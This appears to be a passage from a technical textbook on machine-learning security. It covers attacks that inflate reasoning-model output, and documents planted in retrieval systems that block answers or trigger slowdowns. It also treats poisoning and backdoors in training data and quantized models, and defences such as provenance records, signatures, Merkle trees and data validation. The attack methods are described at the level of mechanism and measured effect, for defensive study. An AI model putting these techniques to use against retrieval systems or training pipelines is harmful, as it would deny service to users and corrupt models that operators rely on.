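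An attacker can lengthen a reasoning model's output by making problems incomplete or inconsistent. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) describes a program that does this by altering the problems' logical structure. Across four reasoning models, the program lengthened output by up to 26.1 times on a standard set of mathematics problems. Its altered problems also lengthened output more than problems from which people had removed a premise.

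Li and colleagues instead searched for short prompts that produced long outputs, guided only by the length of each answer. They tested eight models and treated 4,096 tokens as the maximum. Their method gave strong results on seven, including models without special training in reasoning, and larger models were no safer than small ones. Finding a successful prompt cost between 2 and 44 cents for the commercial models whose costs they report.

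The two attacks differ in how well they carry over to other models. Prompts that Li and colleagues developed for one version of Llama produced fewer than 800 tokens on other Llama models. They worked much better on models of different designs that had been fine-tuned on the same data, which came from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The researchers infer that fine-tuning probably introduced the weakness, so better control of training data might help prevent it. The altered problems in *Inducing Overthink*, by contrast, carried over from a small model to large commercial ones. This may be because a mathematics problem is contradictory whichever model receives it, while an odd string of tokens may affect only models with a particular training history.

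The user who asks a question may be a victim of a slowdown attack. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* lists attacks of this kind that work through search or retrieval. An attacker puts a difficult but harmless-looking problem in a web page, and a model that reads the page to answer an unrelated question works on the problem too. In tests on three sets of questions, planted problems multiplied the number of reasoning tokens by 12, 13 and 46. The answers still fitted the questions, so the only signs of the attack would be a delay for the user and a higher bill for the company.

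### What one slow request does to a queue

Suppose a server handles one request at a time, an ordinary request takes 1 second, and a new one arrives every 1.25 seconds. Nobody waits, and the server is idle a fifth of the time.

Now one request takes 20 seconds. The next customer arrives 1.25 seconds after it starts and waits 18.75 seconds. The one after that waits 18.5 seconds, and the *k*th customer waits

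19 − 0.25*k* seconds.

The 76th customer, who arrives 95 seconds after the slow request began, is the first who doesn't have to wait. The 75 customers before that wait an average of 9.5 seconds each. On a busier server, where a request arrives every 1.05 seconds, each wait is only 0.05 seconds shorter than the last. The same slow request then delays 379 customers, and the queue takes more than six and a half minutes to clear.

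If one such request arrives every minute, even the first server never recovers. The 48 ordinary requests in a minute take 48 seconds and the slow one takes 20, so each minute brings 68 seconds of work. The queue grows by 8 seconds a minute, and after an hour a new customer waits eight minutes.

Real customers do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait as

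*W* = *λ*E[*S*²] / (2(1 − *λ*E[*S*])),

where *λ* is the average number of arrivals per second, *S* is the time a request takes, and E stands for the average. Because *S* is squared in the numerator, a request that takes 20 times as long counts 400 times as much there. With 0.7 arrivals per second and 1 second for every request, the average wait is about 1.2 seconds. If 1 request in 100 takes 20 seconds instead, it rises to about 10.5 seconds, although the share of time for which the server is busy rises only from 70 to 83 per cent.

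Most language model servers work on many requests at once, so a slow request occupies only part of the machine. However, the server stores intermediate results for every unfinished answer, so many slow requests may use up its memory. Li and colleagues demonstrated this on their own small server, which ran a model of 8 billion parameters on four consumer graphics cards. They sent ten of their prompts a minute, each of which took about four minutes to process. At that rate, about 40 answers (10 × 4) are unfinished at any time, and more once the machine slows down. Memory use on the busiest card rose from at most 4 gigabytes to 8 after 80 prompts, and many requests then failed or timed out.

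### One document that blocks an answer

Many companies connect a language model to a collection of documents, so that it can answer from their own up-to-date material and not only from its training. In this arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system works in four steps:

1. It converts every document into an embedding, here a list of numbers for a whole text, and stores the result. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
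2. It converts the user's question in the same way.
3. It picks the *k* documents whose embeddings are most similar to that of the question. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, *q*·*d* / (|*q*||*d*|).
4. It gives the question and those *k* documents to the language model, which writes the answer.

Anyone who can add a document to the collection a retrieval system searches can put text in front of the model. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) tested whether a single document could stop such a system from answering a particular question. They used two collections, one of 2.6 million Wikipedia documents and one of 8.8 million web documents, with 100 questions for each. The system retrieved five documents per question, so the model normally received four sound documents along with the planted one. They counted a question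 as blocked if the system answered it before they added the document but not afterwards.

Across six small and medium-sized models and several settings, the main method blocked between 28 and 73 per cent of the questions. The model typically responded that it lacked information or that an answer might be harmful or misleading. The system retrieved the planted document for its target question more than 97 per cent of the time, and never for the other questions tested. A business owner could use such a document to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary, and the refusal would look ordinary. The bank's support staff would have no false statement to check, and the chatbot would answer every other question as usual.

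The attack assumes that the attacker can query the system repeatedly and knows the exact wording of the question. When Shafran and colleagues reworded the questions, the blocking rate fell to between 2 and 16 per cent. Documents built against the smaller models blocked at most 13 per cent of questions on larger models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Documents built directly against three commercial models blocked 3, 1 and 3 questions out of 10, but ten questions are too few to show how vulnerable those models were.

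Shafran and colleagues also argue that "safer" models are easier to block because they refuse more readily. In their tests, Llama 2 7B was the easiest model to block, and it had the best overall score on a trustworthiness benchmark. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison covered only three models.

### Contradictions without an attacker

A document written without malicious intent might also block an answer. In one variant of the experiment, Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4 write short passages in plain English, most of which contained no instructions to the model. One passage described details of a film's shooting location as "elusive", and the system then stopped answering a question about the location. Depending on the setting, such passages blocked between 1 and 53 per cent of questions that the system had previously answered using the other retrieved documents.

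Outdated pages written in good faith can read much like this. Suppose the bank's help pages include one from 2024 that describes the refund period as under review and one from 2026 that sets it at 60 days. A model that receives both might give the newer figure, mention both, or reply that it doesn't know. The experiment suggests that the last outcome is a real possibility, but the evidence is indirect. GPT-4 wrote the passages to prevent an answer, and each planted document began with the question itself, which ordinary pages rarely do.

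If one help page gave 30 days and the other 60, a reasoning model might also spend a long time trying to reconcile them. The conflict would resemble the inconsistent problems in *Inducing Overthink*, though a model may stop reasoning about two help pages sooner than about a mathematics problem with no solution.

Refusals can also depend on how a question happens to be worded. When Shafran and colleagues reworded questions without planting a document, the systems they tested stopped answering in 5 to 14 per cent of cases and started answering in 6 to 10 per cent. A rise in refusals is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and a bank should first check whether it has added or changed any documents. Removing outdated pages and giving the model the date of each page it reads would fix the problem in the refund example without any special security measure.

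### Excluding documents and limiting requests

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, recommend different defences for attackers who control outside content and for those who write prompts themselves. The defences they list for outside content include approved lists of sources, labels that show where a document came from, and filters on what the system retrieves, while those for prompts include rate limits and monitoring for abuse.

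This division makes sense because a company can choose its documents but not its customers' questions. The bank can restrict its chatbot to pages that its own staff have approved, and digital signatures can show that nobody has altered them since. These checks keep planted pages out of the collection. A customer's question, like the long shop description, can pass every check and still delay other requests. Knowing who sent it helps the bank charge or block that person later, but doesn't reduce the computation needed to answer it.

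#### Controls on documents

A list of approved sources does not help a system that has to read what strangers write, such as one that summarises reviews, so the company has to check the content. Documents made with Shafran and colleagues' main method were hard for a language model to predict, with an average perplexity of 291 against 16 for ordinary documents, so a filter could separate the two groups well. But it would probably miss the plain-English passages, as well as documents that instruct the model not to answer, which blocked up to 90 per cent of questions in some settings.

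A further defence, SecAlign, trains the model to ignore instructions inside documents. In a test with 20 questions, it reduced the success rate of attacks using either instructions or gibberish to at most 20 per cent, though it may also make the model ignore some legitimate instructions. Retrieving ten documents instead of five was a weaker defence. It lowered the blocking rate from 66 to 51 per cent for one model and from 39 to 26 per cent for another, and the model had to process more text for every answer.

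A company could also investigate a refusal by rerunning the question, leaving out a different document each time. If the model answers only when a particular document is missing, a person should review that document. With five documents, each refusal takes five extra runs, so the company would have to reserve this method for important questions.

#### Limits on each request

The simplest limit is a cap on output length, and the right cap depends on the task. The fraud model that reads shop descriptions only has to return a category, so the bank could limit it to 20 tokens without losing anything. A chatbot that explains mortgages needs many more.

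Li and colleagues consider output limits a poor defence. On their small server, a limit of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, 256 still allowed a serious slowdown, and only 128 kept the service stable. But ten requests a minute at 256 tokens come to 43 tokens a second, which many commercial servers could easily produce. The result therefore reflects the weakness of that server more than a general problem with output limits. A company has to base its limit on what its own machines can handle.

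A limit on computing time works whatever the cause of the delay. If the server in the queue example stopped every request after 5 seconds, the slow request would delay 15 people by an average of 2 seconds, instead of 75 people by an average of 9.5 seconds. One slow request a minute would no longer overwhelm the server, because it would have 53 seconds of work in each minute. Before setting such a limit, the operator needs to know the worst case as well as the average. In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues recommended planning for the worst case, and pointed out that this also catches unexpected energy use when there is no attack.

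Software can instead try to detect runaway output and stop it early. Li and colleagues tested a detector that looked for repeated sequences of four tokens, on a larger server with eight data-centre processors. The service still collapsed after several tens of their prompts, because the outputs kept returning to the same content without repeating it word for word. The detector also slowed the server from the start, since it had to inspect every answer. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* proposes tracking which parts of the text a model attends to as it writes, to distinguish a model that keeps rechecking its reasoning from one stuck in a loop of words.

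Fair scheduling worked better in the same test. The server gave each request a fixed allowance, for example 1,024 tokens, and then moved the request behind the others that were waiting. This kept the service running under an attack from a single user, but it slowed down legitimate requests that needed long answers. It would also still leave people waiting if many users sent requests that needed a lot of computation at once.

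Limits per customer should count tokens or computing time as well as requests. Ten requests a minute produce 2,500 tokens if each output is 250 tokens long, but about 328,000 if each reaches the small server's 32,768-token maximum. The company also has to limit agents' tool calls, since Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list expensive tool loops among the threats to availability.

If the bank sets a single daily spending limit for the whole chatbot, one person can use it up and shut out every other customer until midnight. The bank can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each customer and using total spending to alert its staff instead of switching the service off.

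Even with all these limits, a customer who asks about refunds gets no answer if the chatbot uses up its whole allowance on a problem hidden in a forum post. Asking again won't help while the post is still in the collection.

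## Provenance: showing where data came from and that they are unchanged

A bank that approves a set of help pages or payment records needs to know that its model later reads those same files. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who has held them and what each holder did to them. Cryptography can make this record very hard to falsify, but an accurate record can still describe bad data. Two of the bank's earlier problems illustrate this.

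| Property | What the bank wants to know | Amounts in cents | Disputed petrol purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Where did the records come from, and who handled them? | Known | Known |
| Authenticity | Did the named source really send them? | Yes | Yes |
| Integrity | Are they unchanged since the source sent them? | Yes | Yes |
| Quality | Do they suit the model? | No, the unit is wrong | No, although the format is right |
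| Truth | Do they match what happened? | Yes, the groceries did cost 3,500 cents | No, the purchases were not fraud |

Both sets of records would pass any cryptographic check, because these checks detect whether somebody swapped or edited records between the source and the model.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one amount in it from €35 to €36 gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A bank that recorded a file's hash in January can therefore hash the file again in June and compare the two hashes to see whether even one character has changed.

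A recorded hash can reveal changes to a file only if the attacker can't change the hash too. If a data supplier publishes a file and its hash on the same web page, an intruder who replaces one can replace the other. Digital signatures solve this problem with two linked keys. The supplier keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make a new one.

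The bank also has to know that the public key belongs to the supplier. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, can confirm this. Sigstore, a framework for signing software, instead has signers log in with an online account and records each identity and signature in a public log (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025, *Sentry*).

A log is append-only if people can add entries but can't change or remove old ones unnoticed. One way to do this is to include in each entry the hash of the previous one. Someone who altered entry 500 would then have to recompute every later entry to hide the change, and anyone who had saved a recent hash would see that it no longer matched. Someone with permission to add entries can still add a false one.

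### One data set from the till to the training run

Suppose the bank prepares a million labelled purchases for its fraud model. It could keep a signed record of each step:

1. The export program copies the purchases from the payment database. It signs a record with the file's hash, the time, and the version of the supplier's software.
2. The conversion program changes foreign amounts into euros. Its record gives the hash of the file it read, the hash of the file it wrote, and the version of its own code.
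3. The disputes department labels each purchase "fraud" or "legitimate" and signs a record with the hashes from before and after.
4. The training program checks every signature, and checks that each step read exactly the file that the previous step wrote. If anything fails to match, it stops. Otherwise it trains the model and signs a final record with the hashes of the data set and the model.

The in-toto framework provides a standard format for recording the hashes of the files that enter and leave each processing step. If an employee secretly edits a file between the second and third steps, the hash recorded at the end of the second won't match the one recorded at the start of the third. Comparing hashes won't reveal an edit that an employee in the disputes department makes while labelling the data, because that step's output hash is computed after the edit.

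The version of the supplier's software is worth recording. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that an outside source can change its format or cleaning methods without notice, and that the change enters the data unnoticed unless the pipeline records the state of the source at the time. In the bank's case, this record would have helped staff find out when the switch to cents happened, though it would not have stopped it.

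### A Merkle tree for a million purchases

A single hash of the whole file reveals that something has changed but not what. It is also awkward for an auditor who wants to check one purchase, because the auditor would need the entire file. A Merkle tree solves both problems by hashing each purchase separately and then combining the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. For four purchases with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄,

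*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄), root = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄).

To prove that the third purchase belongs to the set, the bank gives the auditor the purchase itself, along with *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The auditor hashes the purchase to get *h*₃, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, combines that with *h*₁₂, and compares the result with the root that the bank signed earlier.

A proof for one purchase in a set of four needs two extra hashes, and each doubling of the set adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for one purchase in a million needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and a proof for one in a billion needs 30. The auditor never sees the other customers' purchases.

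*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) applies such a tree to a model that recognises vehicles by their sound. Relabelling 48 recordings of trucks as cars, about 0.5 per cent of the data, made the model mistake 95.7 per cent of the trucks in the test for cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent because trucks are rare, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the attack. Each recording's hash in the tree covers its label as well as its sound, so changing one label changes the root, and the training program does not start.

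The numbers in this experiment call for some caution, because the 48 recordings were about a quarter of all the trucks in the training set, and the largest test supposedly relabelled 192 trucks when the paper counts only about 182. More importantly, the tree reveals only changes made after someone computes the root. Dahme lists a compromised labelling company among the possible attackers, but such a company could deliver its false labels before then.

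Merkle trees are also inconvenient when a training program shuffles its data, because the root depends on the order of the samples. Gan and Ghodsi use a lattice hash instead, which adds up the samples' individual hashes in a special kind of arithmetic. The order then makes no difference, and the bank can withdraw purchases by subtraction:

*L*(all purchases) − *L*(withdrawn purchases) = *L*(remaining purchases).

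### The price of pinning hashes

In hash pinning, the publisher stores the hash of each picture beside its web address so that downloaders can discard changed files. This defeats an attacker who buys an expired domain, provided the publisher computed the hashes before the attacker took over.

A strict check also discards pictures that changed for innocent reasons. In the collection that Carlini and colleagues rechecked in 2023, it would have discarded 1.8 million pictures, or 62 per cent of those still online, although they found no sign of an attack. The losses are probably not random. If a large online shop converts all its photographs to a new format, the check removes all of them from the training set at once.

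A looser check could accept pictures that have only been resized or compressed. But it would also let an attacker make small changes, which tools such as Nightshade rely on. The developer could instead keep a copy of every picture, but this would bring back the problems that lists of addresses were meant to avoid.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote official guidance on these methods, *AI Data Security* (2025), with two other American agencies, CISA and the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including government departments and operators of critical infrastructure.

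The agencies recommend using authoritative sources as far as possible and logging the path that data take through a system. The log should be a signed, append-only ledger, so that no single party can manipulate the data unnoticed. An organisation should sign each data set on receipt, and anyone who later revises the data should sign the revision. Before each training run, the organisation should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, it should abort the run and audit the whole database.

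The agencies also want signatures that resist quantum computers, which could one day forge the types in common use. Dahme notes that signed training records may have to support a model's history for a decade or more. An attacker with a quantum computer could then forge the history of an old model.

An append-only ledger can conflict with the need to delete data, for example when a customer closes an account. The agencies acknowledge that organisations may have to remove older material but don't say how to reconcile this with an append-only ledger. One solution is to keep only hashes in the ledger and store the purchases elsewhere. The bank can then delete a purchase and still show that it was once part of a certain data set, though nobody can examine it again.

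The agencies ask publishers of web collections to download their data again periodically and to remove or review anything that has changed. Reviewing the 1.8 million changed pictures above at five seconds each would take 2,500 hours. The agencies also suggest that buyers require a formal certificate that data sets and models are free from known compromised data, but a supplier could honestly sign one for a data set containing poison that nobody has found yet.

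The agencies advise adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples when there are few of them. This still makes sense against poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance, but it would have done little against the triggers that Souly and colleagues planted later that year.

### What it costs to check, record and prove

Checking that data are unchanged takes fairly little time and storage. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, moves the hashing from a computer's main processor to the graphics processor that trains the model. With 32 samples per batch, authentication on the graphics processor took 13 per cent of the time needed to load and prepare 50,000 small images, compared with 41 per cent on the main processor. For 40,000 texts, it took 5 per cent, compared with 76 per cent. The additional hashes and source labels increased storage by 6.5 per cent for the images and 5 per cent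 for the texts.

Sentry checks the signature on a data set only after the last batch has passed through. By then the model may have trained on altered data for a full pass, and the developer would have to throw that work away. The system also assumes that whoever signed the data was honest.

A record of the whole training run is more useful than a check on the files alone. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a platform that produces an AI bill of materials, a signed list of everything that went into a model. Software companies already use such lists for program components. The AI version adds the data sets, any base model, the training settings and the finished model, with hashes of the files. The platform runs the training itself and does not let customers use their own code, so customers can't misreport what they did.

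Producing the list took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether training took 13 seconds or 231. That is about 3 per cent of the shortest run and less than 0.2 per cent of the longest. But the longer runs only made more passes over the data. A much larger data set would take longer to hash, and these timings don't show how much longer. The platform supports only a few standard types of model, and its developers describe it as a proof of concept.

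A customer who doesn't trust the platform could ask for a zero-knowledge proof, which would let them verify a computation without seeing the data behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes such proofs for fine-tuning. The developer first commits to a Merkle root of the approved data, in which each example's hash also covers its source, licence and preparation. They then prove for every training step that the batch came from the approved set and that the change to the model was computed from that batch.

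In a preprint, the researchers report from their own measurements that each training step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, and that a customer can verify the final proof, which is 4 to 6 megabytes, in less than 0.2 seconds. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take roughly 5 to 9 hours, unless several machines shared the work. They tested only a common shortcut in which the developer trains small additions to a model and leaves the rest unchanged.

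The same method can prove that training stayed within quotas, such as a rule by the bank that no supplier may provide more than 1 per cent of the examples in a pass. This would limit the general damage from one bad supplier. It would protect less against a hidden trigger, since 1 per cent of a large data set may be far more than 250 documents.

Another option is to repeat part of the training. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, have the trainer commit to saved states of the model under Merkle roots, before anyone knows which segments of the run a verifier will choose to repeat. If the trainer faked a share *s* of the segments, *k* random checks catch at least one with a probability of

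1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

If a tenth of the segments are faked, 20 checks have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one, and 44 checks have a 99 per cent chance. The checks are quick, but the verifier must also train a comparison model, which brings the total work to between 1.5 and 2.3 times that of one retraining. The researchers tested the method only on models with up to 500,000 parameters. They also warn that attackers can fool an earlier scheme of this kind with less work than honest training takes.

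### Can provenance prevent poisoning?

Dahme calls signed files and committed data sets the only reliable defences against the two poisoning attacks in the study. This is reasonable if the attacker edits files after they are signed, but wrong if the attacker can write to the data earlier, as most of the attackers described so far could. The bank's ledger would record every false label from the petrol stations unchanged. Likewise, a signed Wikipedia snapshot would keep any vandalised sentence in it, because correcting the sentence would invalidate the signature. A proof of training will also succeed if the approved data are already poisoned. Vandendriessche and colleagues concede that malicious but valid data sets "will evade detection" on their platform.

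#### When the attacker controls the signer

An attacker may also take over the system that produces the records. For ordinary software, an independent person can partly defend against this by compiling the same source code and comparing the hash of the result with that of the published program.

Repeating a training run rarely produces a model with the same hash. Computers round the result of every addition, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), and graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. These differences build up over millions of steps, so two runs produce different parameters even when nobody has tampered with either. A different hash from a repeated run is therefore not evidence of tampering.

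Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that an attacker who compromises a training cluster can plant a backdoor in a model and still issue a valid signed record for it. The usual frameworks for such records, including in-toto, only move trust from the file to its signer. They cite an example from ordinary software. In early 2026, attackers got into the build system of LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models, and published a version that stole passwords and keys. Because the release came from the legitimate build system, that system's signature on it would have been valid.

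They suggest checking hashes wherever a step gives the same result every time, and relying on trust only for the training itself. They count data preparation and quantization as repeatable. Quantization compresses a model by storing its parameters less precisely, for example with about 4 bits each instead of 16. More recent evidence suggests quantization is repeatable only under certain conditions.

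#### When people run a different file

Developers usually sign the full-precision model, but many people who run models on their own computers download a quantized version, often made by a stranger. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that the developer's signature doesn't cover that version. The stranger can sign it too, but that signature shows only who made the file, not whether it contains a backdoor.

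Users can check that a quantized model came from a signed model by quantizing the signed model again and comparing the hashes. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, and found 198 with usable files. None of the 198 recorded everything needed for this check, partly because the format has no field for the compiler and other details of the computer that made the file.

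In a trial with four repositories, the published information was not enough to recreate any of the files in the most common compressed format. But when the researchers supplied two missing settings, they recreated 7 of 8 quantized files exactly on one common type of processor and 5 of 8 on another. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested and increased perplexity by only 0.06 per cent.

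Software developers could therefore probably close this gap with little effort. But a successful check shows only that the compressed model comes from the signed one. If poisoned data have already introduced a backdoor into the signed model, a correctly compressed copy may contain it too, and the hashes will still match.

#### When there is nothing to check

Most text on the web is unsigned. A developer can hash each page when it is crawled to detect later changes, but this won't reveal anything an attacker had already put there. The NSA and its partners recommend relying on consensus between websites instead, for example by trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. They advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use them until there are better ways to establish trust.

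Requiring consensus among sources makes an attack harder, though perhaps not hard enough. Somebody who runs thousands of fake websites, as in the propaganda campaign the OECD describes, can publish the same claims on all of them. The rule would also remove legitimate material that appears in only one place, including much of the rare information that models already tend to lose.

A valid signature doesn't show that a document is safe to train on, because someone who writes 250 poisoned documents can sign them all. The agencies recommend content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and edits, but note that these can't show whether the content is "true". Signatures would still make it easier to find the other 249 documents once somebody had recognised the first, at least if the attacker signed them all with the same identity.

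### Tracing, withdrawal and retraining

Provenance is therefore most useful after somebody has found a problem. Suppose the bank discovers in June that the false disputes at the petrol stations began in March. With good records, it can proceed as follows:

1. Search the ledger for every purchase at the chain that was labelled "fraud" since March.
2. Find each version of the training data that includes those purchases, and each model trained on those versions.
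3. Return to the last known good version, the most recent model that passed its checks and worked.
4. Remove the suspicious purchases, compute a new root for the remaining data, and train a new model.

Tools such as DVC and lakeFS help with the second step by saving fixed snapshots of a data set. The bank should also record which model made each decision, so it can find the customers whose payments it wrongly declined. It has to do all this from the start. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody can reconstruct a training run's history by repeating the run, so the record made at the time is the only authoritative account.

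In late 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion captioned images. Developers had used the collection to train Stable Diffusion and many other image generators, but without provenance records, nobody could list all the models derived from it. The publisher of a data set can withdraw it, but this does not affect copies others have downloaded or models they have already trained.

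Deleting an example from a data set does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Some researchers are working on "unlearning", which tries to remove that influence without training from scratch. Akgül and colleagues point out that after unlearning, the developer would have to issue new proofs of training or cancel the old ones.

A developer who knows the order of the training data can restart from the last checkpoint before the first poisoned example. How much training this saves depends on where the poisoned examples are. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first one appears on average after 1/251 of the run, or 0.4 per cent, so the developer has to repeat nearly everything. If they all came from a supplier whose data appeared only in the last tenth of training, the developer can keep the first 90 per cent. A full retraining might take a night for the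 bank's fraud model and months for a large language model.

A company that rents its model from a provider has fewer options, because it can't return to a version the provider no longer offers. Even a bank that owns its model can return only to the snapshots it has kept. If it keeps three months of snapshots and the false disputes began five months ago, every snapshot already contains false labels.

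## Validation: checking format, consistency and distribution

Signatures would have shown the bank that the amounts in cents came unaltered from its usual supplier. But to find out that its fraud model could not use them, the bank has to compare them with a schema, a written list of the fields that data must have, with their types, permitted values and limits. Data validation means automatically checking data against such expectations before a model trains on the data or uses it to answer a request.

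### The cents error against a short schema

A schema for the fraud model might look like this, with invented limits.

| Field | Type | Rule for each purchase | Rule for all purchases in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase number | Text | Present | No duplicates |
| Amount in euros | Number | Above 0, at most 5,000 | Median between 15 and 80 |
| Hour | Whole number | 0 to 23 | None |
| Country of the shop | Two-letter code | On the bank's list | Present in every purchase |
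| Type of sale | Text | "Shop", "online" or "phone" | No share more than 0.1 away from its share in training |
| Shop description | Text | At most 500 characters, may be missing | Present in at least 90 per cent |

Suppose that nine customers spend €3, €8, €12, €20, €35, €48, €60, €90 and €250, and the supplier sends these amounts in cents.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the amount a number? | All nine pass |
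| Is it above 0? | All nine pass |
| Is it at most 5,000? | Six pass, and the three largest fail |
| Is the median between 15 and 80? | Fails, because it is 3,500 instead of 35 |

If the bank rejected the three purchases that exceed the upper limit, the model would still decline five of the other six, because their amounts in cents are above its cut-off of 400. The bank learns more from the share of purchases that exceed the limit. If 1 in 1,000 normally does, 3 in 9 is a clear sign that something is wrong with the source.

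The bank needs both the range check and the median check. If the supplier switched only a tenth of its terminals to cents, the median would hardly move, but about 3 per cent of purchases would exceed 5,000, more than 30 times the usual share.

A change of units is easy to detect even in a small batch. Multiplying every amount by 100 adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to each logarithm. The logarithms of the nine amounts have a standard deviation of about 1.3, so the average for *n* such purchases varies by chance by about 1.3/√*n*. For 100 purchases this is 0.13, so the error moves the average by about 35 times the chance variation. Smaller errors take more data to detect. If the supplier began to leave out a 20 per cent sales tax, the average would fall by only ln 1.2, or about 0.18. This would be hard to distinguish from chance in 100 purchases, but in 10,000 it would be about 14 times the chance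 variation.

The bank could also require a field that states the unit. If a supplier switched to cents and updated this field, its data would fail the check on the first purchase. The check would miss the switch if the supplier forgot to update the field, so the bank should keep the other checks.

### How tools draft a schema

In *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues justify Google's validation system by pointing out that errors in input data can cancel any gains in a model's speed and accuracy. They argue that companies should treat training and inference data as an important production asset.

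Google's open-source tool TensorFlow Data Validation can draft a schema from existing data, according to the TensorFlow guide. When new data arrive, the tool calculates summary statistics and compares them with the schema. For example, TensorFlow's reference says the tool reports an anomaly if a field that should contain only true or false, stored as 1 or 0, contains whole numbers and the largest is above 1.

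The guide also lists less obvious problems, such as a label included among the features by mistake. If the bank's training records had a field for "dispute opened", the model could learn to take the answer from that field. The field would be empty for every live purchase, so the model would do far worse in use than in tests.

Amazon's Deequ drafts rules in a similar way. Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, describe it as a system for writing "unit tests" for data, after the small automatic tests that programmers write for code. It examines a sample and applies simple rules of thumb:

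- If no value in a column is missing, it suggests that none may be missing in future.
- If some are missing, it estimates how many values should be present and suggests the lower end of the likely range as a minimum.
- If a column has only a few different values, it suggests that future values must be among them.
- If nearly every value is different, it suggests that duplicates are forbidden.

For the second rule, suppose that 950 of 1,000 sampled purchases have a shop description. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval starts at

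0.95 − 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1000) ≈ 0.936,

so the suggested minimum would be about 93.6 per cent. With a sample of 100,000 and the same share, it would be about 94.9 per cent.

Schelter and colleagues tested the tool's suggested rules on two data sets by generating them from a tenth of the records and applying them to the rest. Every rule held for comments from the discussion site Reddit. For 5,180 Twitter users, two rules failed. The list of permitted languages covered 99.1 per cent of the remaining users but omitted languages that were rare in the data, such as Turkish and Hungarian. The other rule required every user to have posted a different number of messages, but only 64 per cent of those numbers were unique.

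The faulty language rule was still useful, because it led the researchers to inconsistent spellings such as "en-gb" and "en-GB". To avoid the other mistake, they trained a small model to judge from a column's name whether its values should be unique. The model correctly gave the column for the number of messages a low chance, 2 per cent, but it gave the column for users' screen names only 1 per cent, although screen names were unique. The researchers accept such omissions because they think users will trust a tool more if it misses some rules than if it suggests wrong ones.

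Another reason a person has to review the draft is that the review requires knowing what the fields mean, which the data alone don't reveal. If the bank had drafted its schema in the week after the switch to cents, the tool would have treated a median of 3,500 as normal, and a later return to euros would have set off the alarm.

Schemas also need revision. If the bank starts accepting payments from a new country, the first purchases there will fail the check on country codes, and somebody has to decide whether to correct the data or add the new code to the allowed list. The bank should record each revision and the reason for it with the version of the data it applied to. Otherwise, an employee may widen a limit just to make a failing check pass, and nobody will know later why it is so loose.

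### Checking data that keep arriving

Deequ's users write rules that the data must satisfy, and the software determines which statistics it needs to check them and calculates as many as possible in one pass. In an example from Schelter and colleagues about a video service, the rules require that viewing starts before it ends and that the log contains no more distinct titles than the service offers. The software looks up the number of titles on offer in another system each time. Rules can also be conditional, so that a missing shoe size is an error for a shoe but not for a laptop.

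The bank receives new purchases all day and cannot recount its entire history each time. For many statistics it doesn't have to. If *c* of the *N* old records satisfied a rule, and *c*′ of the *N*′ new ones do, the updated share is

(*c* + *c*′) / (*N* + *N*′),

so the bank has to store only *c* and *N*. In Amazon's tests, the time for such updates stayed constant as the data grew. Checks for duplicates are more expensive because the software has to remember how often each value has occurred. For a column of product numbers, all of them different, updating the old counts was always slower than starting again.

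A percentage calculated over all purchases can hide a fault in one day's data. Suppose 9,950 of 10,000 old purchases had a country code, but only 400 of today's 500 do. The overall share falls only from 99.5 to 98.6 per cent, which may look harmless, while today's share is 80 per cent. Deequ calculates both figures, and the bank should set a limit for each.

### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

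Categories need a different comparison from amounts. Suppose 60 per cent of the purchases in the training data took place in shops, 30 per cent online and 10 per cent by phone. Once the model is in use, the shares are 45, 40 and 15 per cent. Every purchase still has a permitted value, so checks on individual purchases don't detect the change.

The simplest measure is the largest difference in any one category's share. Here it is 0.15, for shops, which exceeds the schema's limit of 0.1. This measure is easy to explain to somebody who has to set a limit.

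Another measure, common in banking, is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ),

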